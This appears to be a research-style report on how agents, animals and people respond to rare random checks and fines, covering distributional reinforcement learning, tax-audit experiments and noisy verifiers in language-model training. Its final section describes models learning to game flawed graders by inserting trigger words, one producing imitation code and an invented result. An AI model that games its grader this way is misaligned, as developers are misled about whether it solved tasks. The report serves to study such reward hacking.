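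This method needs no preset range, but it can miss rare events if it uses too few quantiles. With 20 quantiles, the lowest one is at τ = 0.025. Only 2% of cheats earn −49, so all 20 estimates settle at 1 and the agent values cheating at 1. With 50 quantiles, the lowest is at τ = 0.01 and settles at −49. The other 49 settle at 1, so the average is exactly 0.

### Why these agents can still be risk-neutral

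Both agents choose the action with the highest average, so they are risk-neutral by design. They still played Atari games much better than DQN, an earlier agent that learned only averages. Across 57 games, the median score was 79% of a human player's for DQN, 178% for C51 and 193% for the quantile agent. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the gain to easier learning with neural networks. In Space Invaders, for example, C51 gave actions that would lose the game a substantial probability of a total of 0, and kept this outcome separate from survival.

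The learned distribution can be unstable when two options have the same average reward. Bellemare and colleagues analyse an agent that will later choose between a sure reward of 0 and the coin that pays 1 or −1. Under some tie-breaking rules, the distribution for the earlier situation switches forever between that of the coin and that of the sure reward, although its average stays at 0. The audit example has such a tie at pF = 1.

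A return distribution also doesn't show how unsure the agent is about its estimates. A distributional learner that hasn't been fined yet has seen only rewards of 1, so it overrates cheating just as an ordinary learner does.

### Reweighting outcomes at the moment of choice

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) train a network called IQN that takes any τ between 0 and 1 and outputs the matching quantile of an action's outcomes. To estimate the action's average, the agent draws values of τ evenly from that range and averages the quantiles. Drawing low values more often makes the agent risk-averse, and drawing high values more often makes it risk-seeking. For instance, if it draws only from 0 to 0.1, it ranks actions by the average of their worst 10% of outcomes (CVaR).

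The table applies some of the paper's rules to the audit example, assuming the agent has learned the true distribution. A rule's weight on the fine is the share of draws that land on the fined outcome.

| How the agent draws τ | Weight on the rare fine (true chance 2%) | Value of cheating, F = 50 | Weight on the frequent fine (true chance 20%) | Value of cheating, F = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 2% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
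| Only from the lowest 10% | 20% | −9 | 100% | −4 |
| Strongly tilted towards high values (Wang's formula, η = 1.5) | 0.02% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.95 |
| With a formula fitted to human choices (η = 0.71) | 0.4% | 0.79 | 14% | 0.32 |

The last formula makes the agent draw fewer values from both ends of the distribution, so it gives less weight to rare fines.

As discussed in the first section, choices alone can't distinguish a risk attitude from a distorted probability. A distributional agent could help because its designer can inspect the learned distribution. If the distribution correctly gives −49 a probability of 2% and the agent still prefers cheating, the cause is how the agent chooses. If the distribution gives −49 a probability well below 2%, the agent has misjudged the risk.

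However, sampling τ can add errors even when the agent has learned the distribution perfectly. IQN used 32 random values of τ for each decision. There is a 52% chance that none of them falls below 0.02, and the agent would then value cheating at 1, however large the fine. Using enough evenly spaced values of τ would avoid this.

### Results in games and navigation

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues tested risk-averse and risk-seeking versions of IQN on six Atari games and compared their average scores with those of the risk-neutral version. Both risk-averse versions did much better than the neutral one in Asterix and Assault, though the more cautious one did somewhat worse in Q*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking version did significantly worse than the neutral one in three of the six games. The researchers don't know why caution raised average scores, but they suggest it may have kept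 the agent alive longer, which often earns more points.

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to follow a route without hitting obstacles. Their agent takes its level of caution as an input, so a user can change the caution level without retraining the agent. They tested each agent for 500 episodes in environments it hadn't seen, with sensors that covered either a narrow field of view or only scattered directions.

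| Agent | Collisions per episode, narrow sensors | Average reward, narrow sensors | Collisions per episode, scattered sensors | Average reward, scattered sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |
| Risk-neutral agent with an adjustable collision penalty, set to double | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |
| Distributional agent, neutral setting | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
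| Distributional agent, a risk-averse setting | 0.48 | 512 | 0.17 | 479 |

Doubling the collision penalty, which is like raising F, reduced collisions less than risk aversion did. But the distributional agent had fewer collisions than the ordinary agent even at its risk-neutral setting, so risk aversion explains only part of the difference. With the scattered sensors, the setting with the fewest collisions earned a slightly lower reward.

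Choi and colleagues also ran the agents on a real robot, once in each direction along a 53.7-metre office course. The ordinary agent had five collisions in total, while the adjustable agent had at most one at each of the four settings tested. Two runs per setting are too few to compare the settings with each other.

### Risk at each step and risk overall

An IQN agent applies its risk measure at every step to the rewards still to come. In *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) show that such an agent can score poorly on that measure over a whole task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) nevertheless describes the resulting policies as maximizing the measure.

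In their example, an agent makes the same choice twice. It can accept a sure loss of 5, or take a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. It judges options by their worst 10% of outcomes. At the second choice, the gamble's worst 10% is a loss of 10, so the agent accepts the sure loss. At the first choice, it expects to lose 5 later, so it compares −15 for the gamble with −10 for the sure loss and again accepts the sure loss. Its total is −10. If it had gambled twice, it would have lost both times with a probability of only 1%. The worst 10% of totals would then be made up of −20 (1%) and 90 (9%), with an average of

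(0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = 79

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Trajectory Q-Learning, adds the rewards the agent has already received to the distribution, so the risk measure applies to the total reward. The agent's choices can then depend on its earlier gains and losses. Zhou and colleagues prove that improving a policy this way never makes it worse by the chosen measure, although learning from arbitrary starting estimates may not converge. In a small grid, some squares gave a certain reward of 20 and others gave 100 with probability 0.75. The ordinary IQN agent chose the certain rewards, while Trajectory Q-Learning found a route with a higher CVaR. In a simulated driving task with random penalties, it did much better than a step-by-step agent when the penalties were large, but the difference was smaller when they were small.

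Another option is to make caution at each step the goal itself. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) proves that value learning for a fixed policy then converges under standard conditions on the step sizes. An agent with this goal never has reason to abandon its earlier plan, but Zhou and colleagues consider the goal short-sighted.

For random checks, though, short-sighted caution can be useful. Suppose p = 0.02 and the fine is only 10, so a cheat earns 0.8 on average. The worst 10% of outcomes for a single cheat average −1, so an agent that applies CVaR at each step stays honest. Over 100 cheats, the worst 10% of totals average about 53, so an agent that applies CVaR to the total would rather cheat 100 times than stay honest throughout. Correcting the inconsistency could therefore make random checks less effective when cheating earns more than honesty on average.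 The two approaches agree when the agent gives only one answer and receives one reward.

### Two peaks, and a test that comes close

When checks are random, a distributional learner could represent the rewards for cheating as two separate peaks, one for cheats that go unchecked and one for cheats that are caught. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar case without checks. Their agent chose between two destinations on a three-by-three grid. One gave a reward of about 0.3, and the other gave about 1 with probability 0.75 and about −1 with probability 0.25. The agent learned a distribution with a separate peak for each of the second destination's two rewards.

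Théate and Ernst's agent gives equal weight to the average and the 10th percentile of an action's total reward. In one grid, an ordinary DQN agent chose the riskier destination and earned an average of 0.3, with a 10th percentile of −1.25. The risk-weighted agent chose the safer destination and earned an average of 0.1, with a 10th percentile of −0.13. In another grid, the risk-weighted agent's average was only slightly lower than the DQN agent's (0.333 compared with 0.347), while its 10th percentile was much higher (0.02 compared with −1.03).

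The same rule would work badly with rare checks. At p = 0.02, the 10th percentile for cheating is 1, because 98% of cheats earn 1. With a fine of 50, the agent would value cheating at (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and cheat, even though the rule is meant to make it cautious. Under the frequent fine, the 10th percentile is −4, so the agent would value cheating at −2 and stay honest. The agent therefore needs a risk measure that takes account of the smaller peak, as well as a learned distribution that keeps the two peaks apart.

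None of these experiments involved random checks. Researchers could test the idea directly by training a distributional agent under both fines and seeing whether it learns the size of the smaller peak and whether that size affects its choices.

### Learning faster from good surprises

An agent can also have a built-in risk attitude without storing a distribution, if it learns at different speeds from good and bad surprises. Suppose it moves its estimate v towards each reward X, with a step size proportional to a when the reward is higher than v and to b when it is lower. The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward movements balance:

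a × E[(X − v)⁺] = b × E[(v − X)⁺]

The plus sign means that a difference counts only when it is positive. The solution is called an expectile, and it equals the ordinary average when a = b. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) credits Newey and Powell (1987) with this characterization and shows that the solution is unique. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that a learner with unequal rates converges to the expectile.

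In the audit example with the rare fine, an agent that learns twice as fast from good surprises has a = 2 and b = 1, so

2 × 0.98 × (1 − v) = 0.02 × (v + 49)

which gives v ≈ 0.49. The agent values cheating at about half a point, as a risk-neutral agent would if it put the chance of a check at about 1%.

| How the agent learns | Value of cheating, rare fine | Value of cheating, frequent fine | Fine needed at p = 0.02 | Fine needed at p = 0.2 |
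|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast from good surprises | 0.49 | 0.44 | 99 | 9 |
| Equally fast | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Twice as fast from bad surprises | −0.96 | −0.67 | 25.5 | 3 |

Replacing the rare fine with the frequent one hardly changes how much the optimistic learner values cheating. Raising the fine does deter it, whereas no fine could deter the earlier risk-seeking agent at p = 0.02. The optimistic learner needs a fine about twice as large as a neutral learner does.

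These are long-run values, and they take longer to learn when fines are rare. With the rare fine, the error bound in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* guarantees a typical error below 0.5 only after the optimistic learner has cheated about 790 times.

### Evidence from dopamine cells

Several such estimates, each with a different ratio of learning rates, can together describe a distribution. With the rare fine, an estimate that learns ten times as fast from good surprises settles at 0.90, and one that learns ten times as fast from bad surprises settles at −7.5. Animal brains may use a similar scheme. Many dopamine cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the surprise in a learning algorithm.

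In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues analysed recordings of dopamine cells in mice that received rewards of unpredictable size. The cells switched from a negative to a positive response at different reward sizes, whereas they should all have switched at the same size if they compared rewards with the same average. Cells that responded relatively strongly to good surprises tended to switch at larger rewards, as the expectile account predicts. The researchers could also reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the cells' responses. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller and colleagues, 2024) reports that a distributional model also explains recordings from monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex better than a model based on averages.

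*An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet and colleagues, 2025) examines the mouse striatum, a brain region that receives signals from dopamine cells. The researchers varied the average and the spread of rewards separately and found that striatal activity reflected both. Removing the dopamine input disrupted information about the spread but not the average. One major type of striatal cell mainly encoded the upper end of the reward distribution, and another mainly encoded the lower end.

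These recordings suggest that animals learn about the spread of rewards, but they don't show whether the animals like that spread. A brain could represent the whole distribution and still choose the option with the highest average reward, as C51 does.

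## How do people and animals respond to rare and random rewards and penalties?

People who learn the odds of a gamble from experience usually choose as if its rare outcomes were rarer than they are. They accept a gamble with a rare large loss and turn down one with a rare large prize. People who read a description of the same odds tend to do the opposite. In experiments on cheating, frequent small fines deterred people better than rare large fines with the same average, which fits the pattern for odds learned from experience.

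### Rare outcomes count for too little

In a 2003 experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, participants chose up to 400 times between two unmarked buttons. They knew nothing about the payoffs at first but saw the result of each choice. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether the repeated choices were what mattered. They gave each of 100 students three of six problems. Half the students read the odds and payoffs. The other half pressed buttons to draw sample outcomes, as often as they liked and at no cost, and then made a single choice for real money.

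The table shows how often people took the gamble in three of the problems.

| Sure option | Gamble (otherwise 0) | Read the odds | Sampled, then chose once | Chose repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% | 28% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% | 60% |

The gamble averages 3.2 in the first two rows and −3.2 in the last, so someone who maximised the average would take the first two and refuse the last. Most of the students who sampled did the opposite in the last two rows, refusing the gamble on winning 32 and taking the gamble on losing 32. A general taste for risk doesn't explain this either, because those two gambles have exactly the same spread. Underrating the rare outcome explains the choices in all three rows, including the first, where the rare outcome is the 20% chance of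 getting nothing.

Much of this was misjudgement based on small samples. The median student drew only 15 outcomes per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. In the problem with the prize of 32, 18 of 25 students never saw the prize. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of the students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 50% of the other students.

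*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) discusses an objection by Fox and Hadar, who suggest that sampling error explains why people respond differently to odds they experience and odds described to them. If so, people correctly weigh the outcomes they saw, and the difference should disappear once they have seen the rare outcome as often as its probability predicts.

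### Pessimistic beliefs, risky choices

An earlier experiment by Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, meets this condition. Twenty-four students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which also loses 3 on average. After every choice, they saw the results of both options. The gamble's results came in the same order for every student, with exactly 15 losses. The students took the gamble in 74% of all rounds and in 80% of the last 50.

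During those last 50 rounds, the students also estimated the chance that the risky button would produce a loss next time. Their average estimate was 27%, when the actual rate so far was about 16%. They still chose the risky button despite overestimating its risk, and 15 of the 24 students individually showed this pattern.

This makes it harder to separate misjudgement from preference. By the students' own estimate, the gamble was worth about −5.4, clearly worse than the sure −3, so their stated beliefs can't explain their choices. A liking for variable outcomes could explain them, but that conflicts with the finding that people refused the gamble on winning 32. Barron and Yechiam partly explain the choices by suggesting that people rely on a few past outcomes when they choose, even if they know better when asked. Recent results did affect choices, as students took the gamble 56% of the time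 after a loss and 77% of the time after no loss over the whole experiment. Yet they thought a loss was less likely just after one had occurred.

In *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, Blavatskyy (2003) proposes a simpler rule, that people choose whichever option is more likely to give the better result. The rule fits eight of Barron and Erev's problems, with choices averaged over 48 participants. In the one problem where it predicts indifference, choices split 49 to 51. In the audit example, cheating gives the better result whenever no check comes, so someone following this rule would cheat whenever p was below one half, however large the fine. However, other experiments show that people pay some attention to the size of outcomes.

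### Extreme outcomes count for too much

Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, tested risky choices without rare outcomes. They analysed the choices of 56 students between coloured doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 0 or 40 with equal chances. Two more doors worked the same way with losses. The students gambled more for gains than for losses when they had learned the odds from experience, but the same students did the opposite when they read the odds instead.

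*Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience* explains such results with an extreme-outcome rule, under which people give too much weight to the best and worst outcomes in a given setting. Here, the best outcome was +40 and the worst was −40, so overweighting them makes the gamble on gains attractive and the gamble on losses unattractive. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* reports an experiment with 277 people in which this effect persisted after delays of up to seven days between learning and choosing.

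When a severe fine is rare, the bias for rare outcomes and the bias for extreme outcomes have opposite effects. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested the two biases together on 250 students. Each gamble had the same average outcome as the sure alternative, and the students saw the results of both options after every choice.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Is the rare outcome extreme? | Took the gamble |
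|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +36 | No | 91% |
| 90% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −36 | No | 7% |
| 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +4 | Yes | 24% |
| 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −4 | Yes | 79% |

Rarity mattered more than extremity. In every row, most students chose as if the rare outcome hardly existed, though they neglected it less when it was also extreme. They accepted the risk of a rare loss of 40 about 12 percentage points less often than the risk of a rare, disappointing 0, and they gambled on a rare prize of 40 about 18 percentage points more often than on a rare escape from a loss.

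Both biases can occur together because both affect which past outcomes come to mind. Mason and colleagues model a person who recalls three past outcomes of the gamble at random and compares their average with the sure alternative. An outcome with a 10% chance is missing from the sample 73% of the time (0.9³), so the person usually ignores it. When the researchers made the best and worst outcomes slightly more likely to enter the sample, the model's predictions moved closer to the students' choices.

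In the audit example, the basic version of this model predicts a large difference in cheating between the two fines. Someone who recalls three past cheats will remember no fine 94% of the time at p = 0.02, and 51% of the time at p = 0.2. Any remembered fine makes cheating look worse than honesty under either schedule, so people cheat at these same rates. Raising the fine doesn't change the rates unless it makes the fine more memorable.

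### Do people learn to avoid risk?

The hot stove effect predicts that people who see only the results of their own choices will increasingly choose safe options. The evidence is mixed. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* contrasts Denrell and March's work, which suggests the effect is important, with Barron and Erev's experiments, which suggest it is weak.

Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, looked for the hot stove effect in tasks where the risky option's chance of paying off changed over time. The typical participant did not become risk-averse. As the effect requires, participants reacted to recent results, repeating a risky choice more often after a win than after a loss. However, they also showed inertia. Even after a loss, they were more likely to choose the risky option than after a safe choice. Many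 therefore kept taking the risk long enough to see their results improve.

The changing odds may have helped too. If a bad option can become good, it makes sense to go back and check it, whereas an early loss remains relevant when the odds are fixed. The result is therefore weaker evidence about gambles with fixed odds, such as cheating under a constant p.

### Surprises and cues

A person's attitude to risk can also change from one choice to the next. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, recruited 30 people, three of whom they excluded, and had them choose between two images at a time to earn points. Two of the four images gave 60 points on average and two gave 40. At each average, one image had a standard deviation of 20 and the other 5. Since the overall average was 50, seeing two higher-average images was a pleasant surprise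 and seeing two lower-average images was an unpleasant one.

With practice, participants came to prefer the more variable image when both were good and the steadier image when both were poor. They chose the variable image about 12 percentage points more often in the first case. Moeller and colleagues explain this through dopamine, which signals surprises and may also affect how the brain weighs good and bad past results. In their model, the value of an option is

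average + k × spread

where k is positive after a good surprise and negative after a bad one. Spread here means the typical distance of a reward from its average, which is about 16 for the variable images and 4 for the steady ones. With k = 0.1, the good images are worth 61.6 and 60.4, so the variable one wins. With k = −0.1, the poor images are worth 38.4 and 39.6, so the steady one wins.

If the model is right, this is a real but temporary preference for risk, because the averages were equal, the participants had 120 rounds with each set of images, and the choice depended on the spread itself. But the explanation is uncertain, because a model with different learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted the choices about equally well overall. That model failed, however, to reproduce the difference between good and poor pairs. The extreme-outcome rule also predicts this difference, because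 the variable good image gave the highest rewards and the variable poor image gave the lowest.

Lights and sounds can also encourage risky choices. In the rat gambling task, a rat chooses among four holes that either give it sugar pellets or make it wait. The best hole gives 2 pellets with probability 0.8 and otherwise a 10-second time-out. The riskiest gives 4 pellets with probability 0.4 and otherwise a 40-second time-out. Both average 1.6 pellets per choice, but the rat waits an average of 2 seconds per choice at the best hole and 24 at the riskiest, so a rat that keeps choosing the riskiest gets much less sugar in a half-hour session.

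Researchers trained 28 to 32 male rats on each of six versions of this task. Rats took more risks when lights and sounds accompanied every win, even if losses had them too. Cues on a random half of trials had no clear effect, and rats with cues only on losses took the fewest risks. Learning models fitted to the first five sessions suggested that cues on wins reduced how much the rats learned from time-outs. This suggests that the rats misjudged the penalties rather than preferring more variable outcomes. Habit may have contributed, since the risk-taking rats trained with win cues didn't change their choices after an hour of free access to pellets.

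### Why random rewards produce persistence

Random rewards also affect how long a behaviour lasts after the rewards stop. Psychologists use the term partial reinforcement for rewarding only some instances of a behaviour. Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009), in *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, describe Ferster and Skinner's classic experiments on pigeons, in which behaviour lasted especially long if the birds were first rewarded every time and later only some of the time.

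Part of the reason is statistical. If every press of a lever has produced food, a single failure shows that something has changed. If one press in ten has produced food at random, there is a 12% chance of 20 failures in a row even when nothing has changed. That chance falls below 1% only at 44 failures.

However, the simple value-learning agent described at the start wouldn't behave this way. Suppose it has a step size of 0.1 and stops pressing once its estimate falls below 0.05. After a reward of 1 on every press, its estimate is 1, and it stops after 29 failures. After the same reward on a random half of its presses, its estimate is about 0.5, and it stops after 22. To persist longer after random rewards, a learner has to take its situation into account. For example, it might recall that earlier runs of failures ended in success and treat a new run as a reason to continue.

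Persistence after rewards stop doesn't show a preference for risk, because the animal isn't choosing a gamble over a sure reward. It may not have learned that the food has stopped. An experimenter could test its preference by offering a choice between two working levers, one that always gives 1 pellet and one that gives 10 pellets with probability 0.1. An animal could choose the sure lever every time and still, if trained on each lever separately, press the random one for longer after the food stopped. Partial rewards can even reduce how often a behaviour occurs overall while making it slower to disappear.

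Similarly, someone who keeps cheating for a while after checks become universal may just be slow to notice the change. Persistence can also help the checker, if occasional checks have made people honest and they stay honest after the checks stop.

### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Kinneret Teodorescu of the Technion, an Israeli university, led four studies, with 816 participants in total, in which people repeatedly had the chance to break a rule for gain. The studies compared a policy of likely inspections and small fines with one of unlikely inspections and large fines. The expected penalty was the same under both. The American Technion Society summarises the result as showing that frequent mild punishments work best.

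People broke the rule less under frequent small fines, even when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance. The difference was larger among participants who had broken the rule more often before enforcement began. It was also larger when inspections were rarer, and it disappeared at moderate inspection rates.

Since the average penalty was equal, the advantage of frequent fines can't come from making cheating less profitable on average. Neglect of rare outcomes fits the results better than a taste for risk, the explanation in Becker's argument about offenders. The advantage disappeared at moderate inspection rates, where even a small sample of memories will usually include a fine. A risk-seeking person should still prefer the larger, less likely fine at those rates, because it still has more spread. So people can respond more to likelihood than to severity without liking risk.

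Evidence from real crime points the same way but is harder to interpret. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation*, an overview of behavioural research, finds the evidence on whether harsher punishment deters people largely inconclusive, but concludes that the chance of being caught and punished matters far more than the size of a fine or the length of a sentence. In one exception, *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of being caught rose. Raising either one alone raises the average penalty, so even a risk-neutral driver would respond. Unlike Teodorescu's experiments, such comparisons can't isolate an attitude to risk.

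Drivers also seem to learn from being caught. Researchers compared drivers whose speeds were just above and just below the cutoff for a ticket. Getting a ticket reduced later speeding by about a third, while a fine more than twice as large had a limited additional effect.

### What people do after an audit

Laboratory experiments on tax have often found the opposite reaction, with people cheating more just after an audit. Luigi Mittone observed this when participants filed 60 tax returns in a row, and he called it the bomb-crater effect. Soldiers in the First World War supposedly hid in fresh craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to hit the same spot. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often attribute the effect to people similarly underestimating the chance of two audits in a row.

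Kastlunger and colleagues tested this explanation with 120 students, who also filed 60 returns each. In each round, a student earned 1,000 units and owed 200 in tax. Students were told that the chance of an audit was 15%. Those caught evading had to pay the evaded tax plus a fine of three times that amount. Compliance fell after audits, most likely because students misjudged the chance of another one. Wanting to win back money lost to fines seemed to matter less. Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), in *Misperception of chance and loss repair*, had also found a sharp fall in compliance after audits, followed by a slow recovery.

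Hiding all income in this experiment gained a student 200 with probability 0.85 and cost 600 with probability 0.15, for an average gain of 80 per round. A risk-neutral student would have evaded every time. The average gain can therefore explain evasion without psychology, but it can't explain why students evaded more after an audit, since the instructions gave the same chance of an audit in every round.

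The timing of audits also affected tax compliance. Mittone found that people who were audited early kept complying for many rounds afterwards, an effect he called the echo effect, while late audits had no such benefit. Kastlunger and colleagues also found that early audits increased compliance. The effect faded during long periods without audits, but in their second experiment one further audit could restore it. Over all 60 rounds, though, average tax payments did not differ significantly between their four audit schedules.

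Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, measured beliefs about audit risk by paying participants for accurate estimates. Participants lowered their estimates after an audit even when they were reminded of the fixed probability every round. When they didn't know the probability, their estimates fell less, and compliance did not drop significantly. When audits targeted the people who reported the least income, compliance rose after an audit, because audited participants learned that they were reporting less than others.

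Kasper and Rablen also show that part of the bomb-crater effect may be a statistical artefact. Someone who already declares everything can't declare more after an audit, and someone who declares nothing can't declare less after a round without one. Both limits make audits look less effective than they are, and about 65% of returns in such experiments declare either everything or nothing. When they corrected for this in the version with a known probability, the estimated effect of an audit changed from negative to positive. Kasper and Alm (2022) compared audited participants with unaudited ones and found no bomb-crater effect, because compliance was volatile in both groups. The misjudgement after an audit seems real, but it is doubtful that it affects behaviour.

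Audits of real taxpayers usually increase compliance or leave it unchanged. Norway's tax authority audited one item on randomly chosen tax returns over several years. People who were found to have misreported complied better for the next six years, even though they paid no penalty. A real audit can teach people that audits happen and what the rules are, whereas participants in a standard experiment already know both.

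People can also learn from the absence of checks. In an online experiment in *Breaking bad* (Hakimov and Kajackaite, 2022), participants who didn't know whether anyone would check their reports began to cheat significantly more after several rounds without a check. This change can come from reasonable inference rather than a mistake or a taste for gambling. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that 20% of reports get checked or that none do. After ten rounds without a check, the probability that checks exist falls from 50% to about 10%. If the possible rate of checking is 2%, the same ten rounds lower that probability only to 45%. Rare checks deter people less, but people also take longer to find out that such checks have stopped.

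## What do unreliable graders teach language models?

Even when a developer checks every answer, a language model can still have something to gamble on, because the check may be wrong. Random grading errors mostly slow training down without changing what the model learns. The model gains from them only if it can try again or if a few of the errors are enormous. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage, since a model can learn to trigger them. If a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer, the model benefits from guessing even under a perfect grader.

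### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

A verifier's false-positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the share of right answers it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and finds that both rates vary widely. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

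Suppose the errors are purely random, so that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

If the model answers correctly with probability ρ, the average reward is FP + Jρ. Subtracting this baseline leaves an average advantage of J(1 − ρ) for a right answer and −Jρ for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would give 1 − ρ and −ρ, so random errors multiply every average advantage by J. For the language-model verifier above, J is about 0.5, so the learning signal is about half as strong as it would be with a perfect verifier.

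When J is positive, training makes right answers more likely on average. When J is 0, the rewards contain no information about correctness and the policy only drifts. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

Random checking can be a special case of this. If perfect checks cover 10% of answers and the developer accepts all the others, the false-positive rate is 90%, the false-negative rate is 0, and J is 0.1. Right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, but the signal is a tenth as strong. This is milder than the audit example, where an undetected cheat earns more than honest work, because here a wrong answer can at best earn as much as a right one.

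### Experiments with flipped grades

*Rate or Fate?* models this process as a choice between slot-machine arms, where each arm is one way of approaching a problem. If w is the total probability of the wrong approaches, then in the simplest version w changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. Only J can change the sign of this expression. For any positive J, the model therefore predicts that w eventually falls to 0, and that errors affect the speed of learning but not the final result. It also predicts no progress on a problem that the model never solves, because w is then 1 and there is no right approach to reinforce.

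The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the correct grades at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt. The table shows its results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
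| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. However, the runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers would eventually have produced the same accuracy as the perfect one. The limit on answer length may also have contributed to the collapse at J = −0.1. The training software gives 0 to answers that exceed the limit, so if the failing model wrote longer answers, this would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

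False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of this. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one in a group of eight is 0.60 with the false positives and 0.75 with the false negatives. Late in training, though, false negatives should do more harm. According to the paper's formulas, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls as 1/t² after t steps if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/t if there are any.

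Random errors can also lower the final accuracy. Developers often penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Training then stops changing the model once the penalty balances the reward signal, which happens sooner when errors weaken that signal.

Other experiments show that J alone doesn't determine how well a model learns. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, so that J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4. In another case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. One possible explanation is that the model had already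 seen the test problems, since it could complete more than half of them when given the first 60% of their text, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct the average reward by replacing each reward r with (r − FP)/J. With 10% of answers checked and the rest accepted, an accepted answer would count as 1 and a rejected one as −9. Like dividing by the probability of a check, this increases the variance, and the increase grows as J shrinks. Gupta and Joshi report that corrections of this kind added at most 6.7 points with real verifiers, and that nobody had tested them on errors that a model can exploit.

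### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error systematic if it depends on the question or on what the answer contains. For instance, a verifier might accept any answer that includes a certain word. A model can learn to trigger this error by using the word, which it can't do with random errors.

Using such a flaw involves no gamble. In the researchers' arithmetic task, an honest attempt was a gamble that initially earned a reward of 1 about 20% of the time, while an answer with the word earned 1 every time. This misconduct had the higher average reward and no risk, so risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents would all choose it. We therefore can't infer a model's attitude to risk from the fact that it exploits a consistent flaw.

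The effect on accuracy depended on what the model tended to write after the trigger word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% when the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python". The model that learned to write "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem properly, whereas the one that learned to write "python" produced imitation program code followed by an invented result. Once nearly every answer contained the trigger word, nearly every answer earned a reward of 1, so the advantages vanished and training could no longer correct the bad habit.

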